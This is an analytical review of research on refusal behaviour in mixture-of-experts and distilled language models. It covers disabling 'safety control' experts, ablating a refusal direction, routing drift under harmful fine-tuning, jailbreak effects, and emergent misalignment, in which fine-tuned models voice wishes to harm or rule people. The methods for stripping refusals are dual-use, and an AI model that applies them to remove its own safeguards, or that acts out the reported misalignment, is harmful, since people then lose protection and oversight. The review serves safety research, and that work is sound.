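*SAFEX* (2025) looked for experts that refusals depend on. The researchers recorded which experts four open-weight models used most on plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless requests. If an expert was among the most used for the plain harmful requests but not for the jailbreaks, they called it a "safety control" expert. They then stopped the router from selecting these experts and measured how often the models still refused plain harmful requests.

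| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Disabling 0.2% of the Qwen3 model's experts cut its refusal rate by 22 percentage points. That is a large effect for so few experts, but the model still refused most of the requests, so the remaining experts could produce refusals on their own.

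It is also unclear how specific these experts are to refusal. *SAFEX* reports no control that disabled the same number of experts at random. In the closest comparison, disabling 15 experts chosen by a cruder version of the method lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points, so the choice of experts does matter. But *SAFEX* also found that harmless requests activated much the same experts as plain harmful ones. Some of the 12 may therefore help process short, direct questions of any kind, and disabling them could have garbled the model's answers as well as its refusals. The researchers did not test the model's other abilities afterwards.

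The same experiment found that jailbreaks change which experts are most active, as in the toy example. It is hard to tell whether this change helps jailbreaks succeed or results from their success, because the researchers counted expert use over the model's response as well as the prompt. Writing an apology would activate different experts from writing instructions, even if routing had played no part in the model's decision to refuse or comply.

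In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied how much of the refusal signal a single expert carries. Earlier work had shown that a model's internal vectors differ in a consistent direction between harmful and harmless prompts, and that removing this direction suppresses refusals. Marbut and colleagues removed it in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and the small open model OLMoE, computing it from either a whole layer's output or a single expert's output. They tested each model with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and with two system prompts that told it to be safe.

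With the whole-layer direction, the models answered between 66% and 94% of 100 harmful requests. The single-expert direction achieved an average of 78% of the whole-layer rate when the researchers chose the best layer and token position for it, and 54% when they used the same ones as for the whole-layer direction.

Both averages are somewhat inflated because they include harmful answers that the models would have given anyway. With no intervention and no system prompt, OLMoE answered 64% of the requests, which is already 71% of the whole-layer rate. Counting only the increase over each model's starting rate lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. The second average also combines very different results, since at the fixed location the single-expert direction did almost as much as the whole-layer one in OLMoE but had no effect in Mixtral.

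These results concern the information in an expert's output, not how much the model depends on that expert. The researchers used the expert's output to find a direction, then removed that direction from the layer's combined output, even for tokens the router had not sent to that expert. They did not disable the expert itself. If many experts carried the same signal, each would look important in this test.

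Marbut and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics can be used to find the experts with the most useful signal. They compared experts that routers selected much more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, or the reverse, with randomly chosen experts from the rest. The first group did better in gpt-oss but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. Even in gpt-oss, the apparent concentration of routing in a few "safety experts" largely disappeared when the researchers counted all four active experts instead of only the top-ranked one. The top four together received 15% of the routing probability, barely more than the 12.5% they would receive if routing were uniform across all 32 experts.

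Part of the refusal signal seems to lie outside the experts. At the fixed location, the expert-based directions produced 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt but a little under half with one. The researchers suggest that refusals prompted by the system prompt come from attention, while those learned in training come from the experts. They did not isolate attention to test this, but if they are right, some refusal behaviour depends on parameters that every token uses.

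Another 2026 study, of five open-weight models, found that routing mostly follows the topic of a request and that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing. If that holds generally, two wordings of the same request should go to many of the same experts. Routing would then be more likely to explain differences in refusals between topics than between wordings.

### What safety training changes

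Studies of safety training bear more directly on the three routes. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (*SEAL*, 2026) came closest to testing the thinner training signal. They attached small trainable adapters to selected experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, which activates four of 60 routed experts per token, and trained only the adapters on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Adapters on three routed experts had about as many trainable parameters as those on the shared expert, and adapters on ten had four to five times as many.

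| Experts trained | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| 3 routed | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared only | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Shared and 3 routed | 8.2% | 61.8% |

Training the shared expert worked much better than training routed experts, even when the routed experts had four to five times the budget. The gap was wider with a different training objective, where 11.7% of answers were harmful after training the shared expert, compared with 24.6% after training routed experts. The margin by which the model preferred the safe response in each pair also ended 38% lower after training three routed experts than after training the shared one.

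This fits the idea that routed experts get less training signal, but it could also happen because an adapter on a routed expert, however well it is trained, affects the output only when the router selects that expert. The margin measures the behaviour of the whole model, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only one model.

The jailbreak results are a bigger problem for the idea that routing makes refusals uneven. Training the shared expert cut harmful answers by 14.4 points on direct requests but by only 9.9 on jailbreaks, so the gap between the two grew. The two tests use different sets of requests, so the gap doesn't measure how much jailbreaking alone raises harmful answers. The gap grew far more in DeepSeek-MoE 16B, where training only the shared experts reduced harmful answers from 61.3% to 8.5% on direct requests and from 70.1% to 46.8% on jailbreaks.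 Every safety token had passed through the experts that the researchers trained, so missed experts cannot explain why the new refusals generalized poorly.

Shared experts are not always the best place for safety training. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose shared expert is about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5-MoE's, the same training lowered harmful answers to direct requests from 5.8% to 1.1%. But when Meng and colleagues disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts, the trained model answered 13.2% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for the original. They suspect that most of this model's safety behaviour is in the routed experts, and that the training disturbed it.

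#### Rerouting instead of repair

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the third route in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse requests wrapped in one of three published jailbreaks. Then they ran the trained model on each prompt using the experts the original model would have selected. If training had repaired the experts themselves, the model should still have refused.

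| Jailbreak | Safe responses, original model | After training | After training, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47% | 99% | 61% |
| Second | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Third | 24% | 100% | 55% |

About a quarter to a half of the improvement remained, so training had repaired some experts. The rest of the improvement depended on the new routing. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to take a shortcut by sending harmful prompts to experts that were already safe.

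The experiment may overstate this. The router and the experts changed together during training, and forcing an old routing pattern onto new experts could damage refusals even if training had not relied on a shortcut. The researchers also developed a method that trains selected experts while the routing is fixed, then keeps the routing of jailbreak prompts close to that of the plain requests. Models trained this way still gave safe responses 94% to 96% of the time under the original routing, but the method had barely changed the routing, so restoring it was a much less demanding test. Ordinary training also diverted harmful prompts only modestly, reducing the use of the experts that the researchers considered unsafe by 15% to 18%.

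Liang and colleagues' own method also failed to generalize when they trained against only one jailbreak. After training on the first jailbreak, OLMoE's safe responses rose from 47% to 100% on that jailbreak but only from 10% to 18% on the second, and they fell from 24% to 20% on the third. A Qwen3 model trained on the third gave safe responses 100% of the time on that one but only 0% and 6% of the time on the other two. Training on all three brought both models to between 98% and 100% on each. The method repaired experts directly and kept the routing stable in these runs, but refusals stayed narrow until the training data covered more jailbreaks. The researchers did not train a dense model for comparison, so these results don't show whether one would have generalized better.

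#### Routing drift in later training

Developers and customers often train a model further after it has learned to refuse. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how this training changes the routing of harmful requests. They compared the router's weights for each request before and after the further training, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In three models, routing drifted as training went on, and the models with more drift gave more harmful answers. This happened even when the new data were harmless, but the effect was much larger when the data included harmful examples.

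A correlation like this could arise simply because more training changes many things at once, so Kim and colleagues added a penalty for routing drift on 100 harmful requests. Training OLMoE on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 62% without the penalty, but only to 5% with it. The model learned the summarizing task almost as well with the penalty. The penalty also cut the rate in larger models, from 84% to 7% in gpt-oss-20b and from 79% to 3% in Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

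This is good evidence that preserving the routing helps to preserve refusals, but it does not show that the router is the weak point. Router scores depend on the vector *u*, which depends on all the earlier layers. To keep the scores stable, training must also keep the model's internal representation of a harmful request fairly stable, and that might protect a dense model too. Dense models can also lose their refusals in later training, and researchers designed most of the rival defences in this study for that case.

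This kind of drift also does not directly explain why R1 refuses less than V3. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, which had not received safety training, so R1 started with no safety-trained routing to drift from.

### Fragile weights and uneven refusals

Disabling an expert removes it for every input, which never happens in ordinary use. The *SAFEX* results show that refusals in these models can be fragile when someone edits the weights, which is a serious weakness in an open-weight model because anyone can edit it. But a model that loses a fifth of its refusals after such an edit could still have refused perfectly evenly before it, if the router always selected the disabled experts when they were needed.

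To show that expert routing makes refusals uneven, a study would have to find that the router skips the experts involved in refusal for particular wordings, that no other part of the network makes up for them, and that the model fails to refuse those same wordings. *SAFEX* comes close to showing the first and third, since jailbreaks changed both the routing and the refusal rate. But it reports these changes as averages over sets of prompts, and would need to test routing overlap on individual requests to connect them.

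Refusal can be concentrated in dense models too. Marbut and colleagues took their method from Arditi and others, who found in 2024 that a single direction in dense models' internal vectors governs refusal. Removing that direction made those models answer more than 75% of harmful requests. Meng and colleagues, citing research on both dense and mixture-of-experts models, put safety-critical neurons at about 3% of the total.

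These are different kinds of concentration. A direction is a pattern in what the model computes, and parameters all over the network may contribute to it, whereas an expert is a particular block of parameters that the router can leave out. A dense model's refusal signal may be just as simple and easy to remove, but there is no router that could skip the parameters producing it. Routing may therefore plausibly add some unevenness of its own. If it does, mixture-of-experts models should refuse less evenly than dense models with the same safety training.

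## Mixture-of-experts models compared with dense ones

The comparisons that researchers have published do not fully test this prediction, mostly because they use finished models that differ in more than architecture.

They also mix two questions. One is whether a model that has learned to refuse still does so after further training, for example on mathematics. The other is whether its refusals extend to inputs unlike those in its safety data, such as a new wording. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if its refusals depended on a few experts that mathematics rarely activates, they might survive training on mathematics but still fail on a harmful request written as a story. Most of the evidence is about further training, but the suspicion about cost-saving models is about new inputs.

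### An early comparison

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *MoE-RBench*. Their largest model uses only about 3.5 billion parameters per token, so the models are now mainly of historical interest. They paired each mixture-of-experts model with a dense one of similar active size and fine-tuned both on the same 50,000 instruction examples, after removing any related to safety. They then tested the models on four sets of harmful prompts and used three automatic judges to score the answers. The two kinds of model were about equally harmful, and in the smallest pair the mixture-of-experts model was safer.

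Models fine-tuned without safety examples refused too rarely for a useful comparison, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 500 harmful requests and suitable refusals mixed in. Harm scores fell further in the mixture-of-experts models than in the dense ones, the opposite of what one would expect if routing left each expert with too little safety training to learn from. But the models' pretraining was not equal. LlamaMoE, which improved the most, came from splitting up Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and training it further, so it started from a larger model than its dense partner, OpenLLaMA 3B.

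Chen and colleagues did test unfamiliar wordings, but on a different task. They trained models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them on reviews rewritten in ten styles, including those of tweets, Shakespeare and the Bible. The table gives accuracy, with the ten styles averaged.

| Model | Type | Original reviews | Restyled reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Dense | 93.8% | 88.8% | 5.0 |
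| Switch-base | Mixture-of-experts | 94.5% | 90.2% | 4.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Dense | 92.4% | 87.0% | 5.4 |
| MoLM-350M-K2 | Mixture-of-experts | 94.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | Dense | 96.8% | 90.8% | 6.0 |
| LlamaMoE-3B-K2 | Mixture-of-experts | 96.6% | 91.1% | 5.5 |

The mixture-of-experts model lost slightly less accuracy in each pair. In MoLM, restyling a review sent many of its tokens to different experts, especially in the middle layers, and heavier restyling changed the routing more. Chen and colleagues think this flexibility helps, while those who argue that routing makes refusals uneven expect it to worsen generalization.

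Refusals could still behave differently. Every example in the review task trains the model to judge sentiment, so most experts probably get plenty of relevant training, whereas safety data are usually a small part of post-training. How a mixture-of-experts model is trained may also matter as much as its architecture. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, MoLM scored 47.3% on unfamiliar data with a mild penalty for unbalanced routing and 45.2% without it, while its accuracy on familiar data hardly changed.

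### Refusals after training on mathematics

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, compared four newer dense models with a mixture-of-experts counterpart for each. They fine-tuned all eight on mathematics problems, using small trainable adapters with the same settings. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 300 harmful requests in ten categories, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful.

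The three ordinary datasets were MATH401 (bare arithmetic), MATH500 (mixed problems) and GSM8k (word problems for schoolchildren). The researchers also made two versions of GSM8k with long worked solutions. They had a language model remove careless reasoning habits, such as looking only for confirmation of a first guess, from one version and add them to the other. The table shows the change in the share of harmful answers, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the unrounded figures, and some differ slightly from the published ones.

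| Model | Type | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8k | Long, careful | Long, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 12.2 | 10.5 | 8.7 | −5.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | −0.4 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 21.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Dense | 1.5 | −0.6 | 5.8 | −6.8 | 21.3 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | Mixture-of-experts | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | −2.6 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
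| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture-of-experts | 4.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 | 29.2 | 36.0 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dense | −4.7 | −3.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| OLMoE | Mixture-of-experts | −2.4 | −4.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| Average | Dense | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.5 | −2.8 | 12.8 |
| Average | Mixture-of-experts | 0.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 16.9 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the three ordinary datasets that mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable. On GSM8k, harmful answers rose by an average of 6.5 points in the dense models and 3.6 in the mixture-of-experts models, which did better in three of the four pairs. The results in the last two columns favor the dense models. Over all five datasets, the mixture-of-experts model did better in 10 of the 20 comparisons.

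The GSM8k averages depend heavily on Mixtral. Without it and its dense partner, Mistral-7B, they would be 4.9 for dense models and 0.1 for mixture-of-experts ones. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics in GSM8k with questions that a model could answer by copying a phrase from the text. After training on this version, harmful answers rose by 13.3 points for Mixtral and 7.2 for Mistral-7B, but fell for the other six models. This suggests that something about Mistral AI's models, whether dense or mixture-of-experts, makes them lose refusals even under undemanding further training.

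The researchers tried to match each pair on training data, training pipeline, release date and active parameters. The OLMo models (1 billion each) and Qwen models (4 billion dense, 3 billion mixture-of-experts) match well on active parameters, but the Phi and Mistral mixture-of-experts models use nearly twice as many as their dense partners. All four mixture-of-experts models also have seven to ten times as many total parameters as their partners.

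It is unclear whether to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model of the same total size or the same active size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides limited evidence from a different task, in which a probe, a simple classifier, reads from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In the two mixture-of-experts models that had dense relatives for comparison, the probe's error was closer to that expected of a dense model with the same total size than of one with the same active size. If refusals follow the same pattern, matching on active parameters compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that is effectively much smaller, and some of the mixture-of-experts model's apparent resistance may come from its size.

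### Broad misalignment after narrow harmful training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers on unrelated subjects then expressed a wish to harm or rule over people.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports that fine-tuning three mixture-of-experts models on insecure code and unsafe medical advice produced less misalignment in the sparser ones. Mixtral-8x7B activates two of eight experts for each token, gpt-oss-20b four of 32, and Qwen3-30B-A3B eight of 128.

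The fine-tuning tasks were the same, but the models come from Mistral AI, OpenAI and Alibaba, which trained them on different data and with different safety methods. Mixtral is also more than a year older than the other two. If sparsity made no difference, the three models would still fall into the predicted order one time in six. None of the three is dense, so the experiment doesn't show how a dense model would have performed.

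In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models, seven of them mixture-of-experts. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, using the same adapter settings throughout but a learning rate chosen for each model. The copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows the effect, which is the secure copy's score minus the insecure copy's, for seven of the models in two training runs.

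| Model | Type | Total parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture-of-experts | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture-of-experts | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mixture-of-experts | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | Dense | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
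| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Mixture-of-experts | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large mixture-of-experts models, became significantly misaligned in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that size matters more than architecture, and they found a correlation of 0.67 between total parameters and the effect, counting GPT-4o as a thirteenth model. But no dense model in the open group has more than 70 billion parameters, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They acknowledge that a few of the largest models could account for the correlation.

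The results do not fit the workshop paper's pattern well. DeepSeek-V3.1 was affected more than Qwen3-235B, although it is sparser, activating about 5.5% of its parameters for each token compared with Qwen's 9.4% or so. gpt-oss-120b is sparser still and was hardly affected, which might be partly due to OpenAI's safety training. When Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned.

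Two architectures could also look alike or very different depending on when the experimenter stops training. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 of 40, by which point it had learned at least 93% of the coding task.

More fundamentally, a model's resistance to broad misalignment is weak evidence of how well it refuses, because such misalignment left refusals almost intact, at least in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested GPT-4o on *StrongREJECT*, a benchmark of harmful requests. After training on insecure code, it refused 98.1% of them, compared with 99.0% both before fine-tuning and after training on secure code. On the unfinished sentences, the insecure-code version scored 13.4 percentage points lower than the secure-code version.

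### Varying the design of one kind of model

In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, whose benchmark is MoE-Bench, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained variants of the same models, avoiding some of the differences between finished models. They pretrained small models on the same text, varying the number of experts, whether there was a shared expert and how the router assigned experts. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned OLMoE and the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-MoE on LIMA, a small curated set of instructions and responses. In each half of fine-tuning, they froze the router, the experts or neither.

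The safety results in the appendix cover only the fine-tuning experiment, so they do not show whether using more experts or adding a shared expert makes a model safer. They also include no dense model. For three sets of prompts, the table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked as unsafe.

| Parts frozen | OLMoE, malicious | OLMoE, hate speech | OLMoE, controversial | DeepSeek-MoE, all three |
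|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| Router throughout | 57.0% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Experts throughout | 54.0% | 75.3% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Router in second half | 57.0% | 68.1% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Experts in second half | 60.0% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 0% to 1.1% |

Qiu and colleagues recommend freezing the router in the second half, which they say gave the least harmful outputs. Llama Guard's verdicts offer little support for this. Compared with freezing nothing, the strategy made no difference on malicious prompts, did slightly worse on hate speech and did 7.5 points better on controversial prompts, a difference of only three prompts if the set has its usual 40. Two other judges also scored the answers, and one judge's scores favour the strategy more clearly. The OLMoE figures may also contain an error, because the results for three freezing strategies match those for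 three router learning rates to every decimal place.

The difference between the two models is far larger than any effect of freezing. Both use expert routing and had the same fine-tuning, yet OLMoE gave unsafe answers to malicious prompts more than half the time and DeepSeek-MoE never did. DeepSeek-MoE has shared experts and OLMoE does not, which fits the idea that shared experts help to preserve refusals. Earlier training is at least as likely an explanation. For instance, if Qiu and colleagues started from OLMoE's base model, it had few refusals to preserve. DeepSeek-MoE's near-perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the results of Meng and colleagues, who found that the same architecture gave harmful answers to 61.3% of direct requests before they retrained its shared experts. Differences in the prompts, the judges or the version of the model must explain the discrepancy.

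Another way to vary sparsity is to activate fewer experts in a finished model than it was trained to use, so that it takes less compute to run. *SafeStart* (2026) is about how this can reduce safety. The method has the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. But as with the experts disabled in *SAFEX*, the model may refuse less simply because it works less well. A drop in safety would therefore not show that a model trained to be that sparse would refuse poorly.

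### The same requests in a different form

Evidence on new kinds of input is scarcer. Yan and colleagues collected some but did not use it to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. Before any fine-tuning, they gave their eight models the HEx-PHI requests and began each answer with a short statement that committed the model either to reasoning carefully or to a careless habit, such as relying on mental shortcuts. The table averages the results from three pairs of these statements. The rise measures how much the share of harmful answers depends on the form of the input when the requests stay the same.

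| Model | Type | Careful | Careless | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 8.8% | 11.2% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | 8.6% | 6.5% | −2.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Dense | 21.1% | 32.9% | 11.8 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | Mixture-of-experts | 15.4% | 14.5% | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 38.9% | 62.2% | 23.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture-of-experts | 50.2% | 76.4% | 26.2 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dense | 28.7% | 39.3% | 10.7 |
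| OLMoE | Mixture-of-experts | 13.3% | 21.7% | 8.4 |

The mixture-of-experts model was more even in three of the four pairs, clearly for Phi and only slightly for OLMo. As with the mathematics training, both of Mistral AI's models did badly, and Mixtral did worse than the dense one. Overall, this pattern is nearly the opposite of what the routing argument predicts. But a statement about how to reason is only one kind of change, and it may have little effect on how the request itself is routed. The caveats about differences in total size and post-training apply here too.

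In a second comparison, Yan and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 200 HarmBench requests with the models' optional thinking mode on and off. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 10.5% to 15.3% in the mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and from 4.5% to 30.2% in the dense model with 32 billion. These two models have almost the same total size, so extra parameters cannot explain why the mixture-of-experts model changed less. Its rise of 4.8 points was close to the 4.5-point rise in the dense model with 8 billion parameters. However, Alibaba post-trained the 32-billion-parameter model differently from the other two, which could explain its much larger rise.

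### OLMo 2 and OLMoE

The best-matched pair in these studies is OLMo 2, a dense model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Both come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and methods. Ai2 used largely the same recipe to post-train OLMo 2 and the January 2025 version of OLMoE, so they should have learned to refuse from similar safety data. The first version of OLMoE, from 2024, used an older recipe and is a looser match. OLMo2-1B and OLMoE both use about 1 billion parameters per token, but OLMoE has about 7 billion in total. Their pretraining also differs.

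In this pair of models, architecture had almost no effect on whether refusals survived further training. Averaged over the five mathematics datasets, harmful answers fell by 1.4 percentage points in OLMo2-1B and by 0.7 in OLMoE. The largest gap was on the long, careless solutions, where harmful answers rose by 0.3 points in OLMo2-1B and by 4.6 in OLMoE, a difference of about 13 answers on a test of 300 requests.

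Whether the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE or the dense OLMo2-1B extends refusals better to a different form of input depends on the measure. OLMoE was much safer overall, with less than half as many harmful answers as OLMo2-1B after the careful statements. Its rate of harmful answers also rose a little less after the careless statements, by 8.4 points against 10.7. But OLMoE was less consistent in relative terms. Its rate rose by a factor of 1.63, compared with 1.37 for OLMo2-1B, and its odds ratio was slightly higher, at 1.81 against 1.61.

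Neither difference is large compared with the variation between statements. OLMo2-1B's change ranged from a fall of 4.1 points with one pair of statements to a rise of 26.9 with another, and OLMoE's rise ranged from 2.0 to 19.0. Given this variation, a comparison of the two models could miss a modest effect of routing in either direction, but it shows no sign of a large one, at least in models this small.

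## What distillation passes on and what it loses

Distilled models rarely have a comparable model trained on nearly the same safety data, whereas OLMoE can be compared with OLMo 2. Because a student model is trained on its teacher's output, the effect of distillation is hard to separate from the effect of the data, and much depends on which prompts the developer chose.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

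The simpler kind of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and trains the student to give each stored token a high probability:

*loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

*x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *q* is the student's probability for that token. This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher is a closed model.

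In the other kind, the student matches the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token *v*. The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence, here with *p* for the teacher's probabilities:

*KL = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))*

Developers often combine this with ordinary fine-tuning on a set of reference answers, using a number α between 0 and 1 to set the balance:

*total loss = (1 − α) × fine-tuning loss + α × KL*

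Suppose a teacher refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and its first token determines which it does. A student that trains on one stored answer sees either a refusal or a compliant answer, but not how likely each was. If the student instead learns to match the teacher's probabilities, it learns to comply 10% of the time.

With enough stored answers, fine-tuning on the teacher's text has the same best solution as minimizing the KL divergence between teacher and student. This is because the average fine-tuning loss equals that divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change. But stored text is easier to clean than probabilities, and developers seldom keep everything the teacher writes. If they threw out the compliant answers, the student would learn to refuse every time.

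Some developers also soften both models' probabilities during training by dividing their raw scores by a temperature. At a temperature of 2, a teacher's 9 to 1 odds of refusing become 3 to 1. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would still comply 10% of the time, but training would give more weight to the less likely option. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) found that higher temperatures made students resemble their teachers less, although the added weight might be expected to help students pick up rare behaviour. The experiments used small image, audio and text models and did not cover refusals.

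Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text also matters. If the teacher writes it and always refuses in the first sentence, the text contains no examples of stopping after starting to comply. A student that sometimes begins with "Sure" has then had no training on how to refuse from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, so the teacher can correct the student even after text that the teacher would not have written.

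The distillation loss is a sum over the transfer prompts, the prompts on which the student imitates the teacher, whoever writes the text. If none of these prompts is harmful, the loss does not directly reward refusals, nor does it protect any ability to refuse that the student already had. A student could match its teacher perfectly on a million algebra problems and still answer a request for a nerve agent that the teacher would decline. The student learns to refuse from the teacher only if the transfer data contain refusals or imply them, for example through reasoning about what a user might do with an answer.

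### What R1's students learned from

DeepSeek made its six distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks the samples down by subject and gives their average lengths, so readers can calculate each subject's share of the tokens.

| Subject | Samples | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
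| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

The training data has no safety category, so any refusals must be among the general samples, which cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and partly reuse V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek does not report how many refusals there are. The general samples are also short, so if every token counted equally in the loss, as is common, they supplied less than 6% of the training signal, and refusals supplied some fraction of that.

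The students also missed R1's safety training. DeepSeek took the reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, after the first stage of reinforcement learning and before the second, which introduced the safety reward. It kept only samples with correct answers and filtered out traces that were hard to read. So the 106,000 labelled prompts behind R1's safety reward had no apparent influence on the text the students were trained on.

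Most of the students also had no refusals for distillation to erode. Five of the six started from base models, and only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from a model already trained to follow instructions and refuse (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). The other five probably never had thorough refusal training, and conventional fine-tuning on the same subjects would probably have left the same gap. Added safety training seems to fill at least part of it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that such training raised the distilled models' accuracy at recognizing risky content from 74.00% to 83.12%.

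Putting R1's refusals into the training data is not enough on its own, however. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distilled models still produced harmful answers after fine-tuning on safe responses written by R1. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning traces that preceded the safe final answers, in which they identified five risky patterns. Removing four of them from the training data did not help the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student was still learning the fifth, a wavering during reasoning that they call weak vacillation. Removing that as well cut the student's attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%.

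### Where reasoning models refuse

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) examines when a reasoning model decides to refuse. A chat model without a reasoning trace has to decide before it writes anything, and earlier work had found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of its response. A reasoning model could decide at any point in its trace.

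They studied two of R1's students, along with Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B was also distilled, from a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. It learned from text written by that teacher and text it wrote itself. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI explicitly trained to reason about its safety policies, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

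The main dataset was 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For the first experiment, the researchers added 500 borderline prompts because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the original prompts. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers from each trace. A judge that saw only the final answer scored it from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance, specific and convincing). If the trace affects compliance, the scores for a prompt should vary less among answers from the same trace.

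| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The variation fell in every model, by about half in R1's students and by 93% in gpt-oss-20b. Part of the drop is an artefact of measuring variation within smaller groups. If one of a prompt's 25 answers complies and 24 refuse, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all 25 but averages only 0.08 within the five groups, even if the trace has no effect on whether the model complies.

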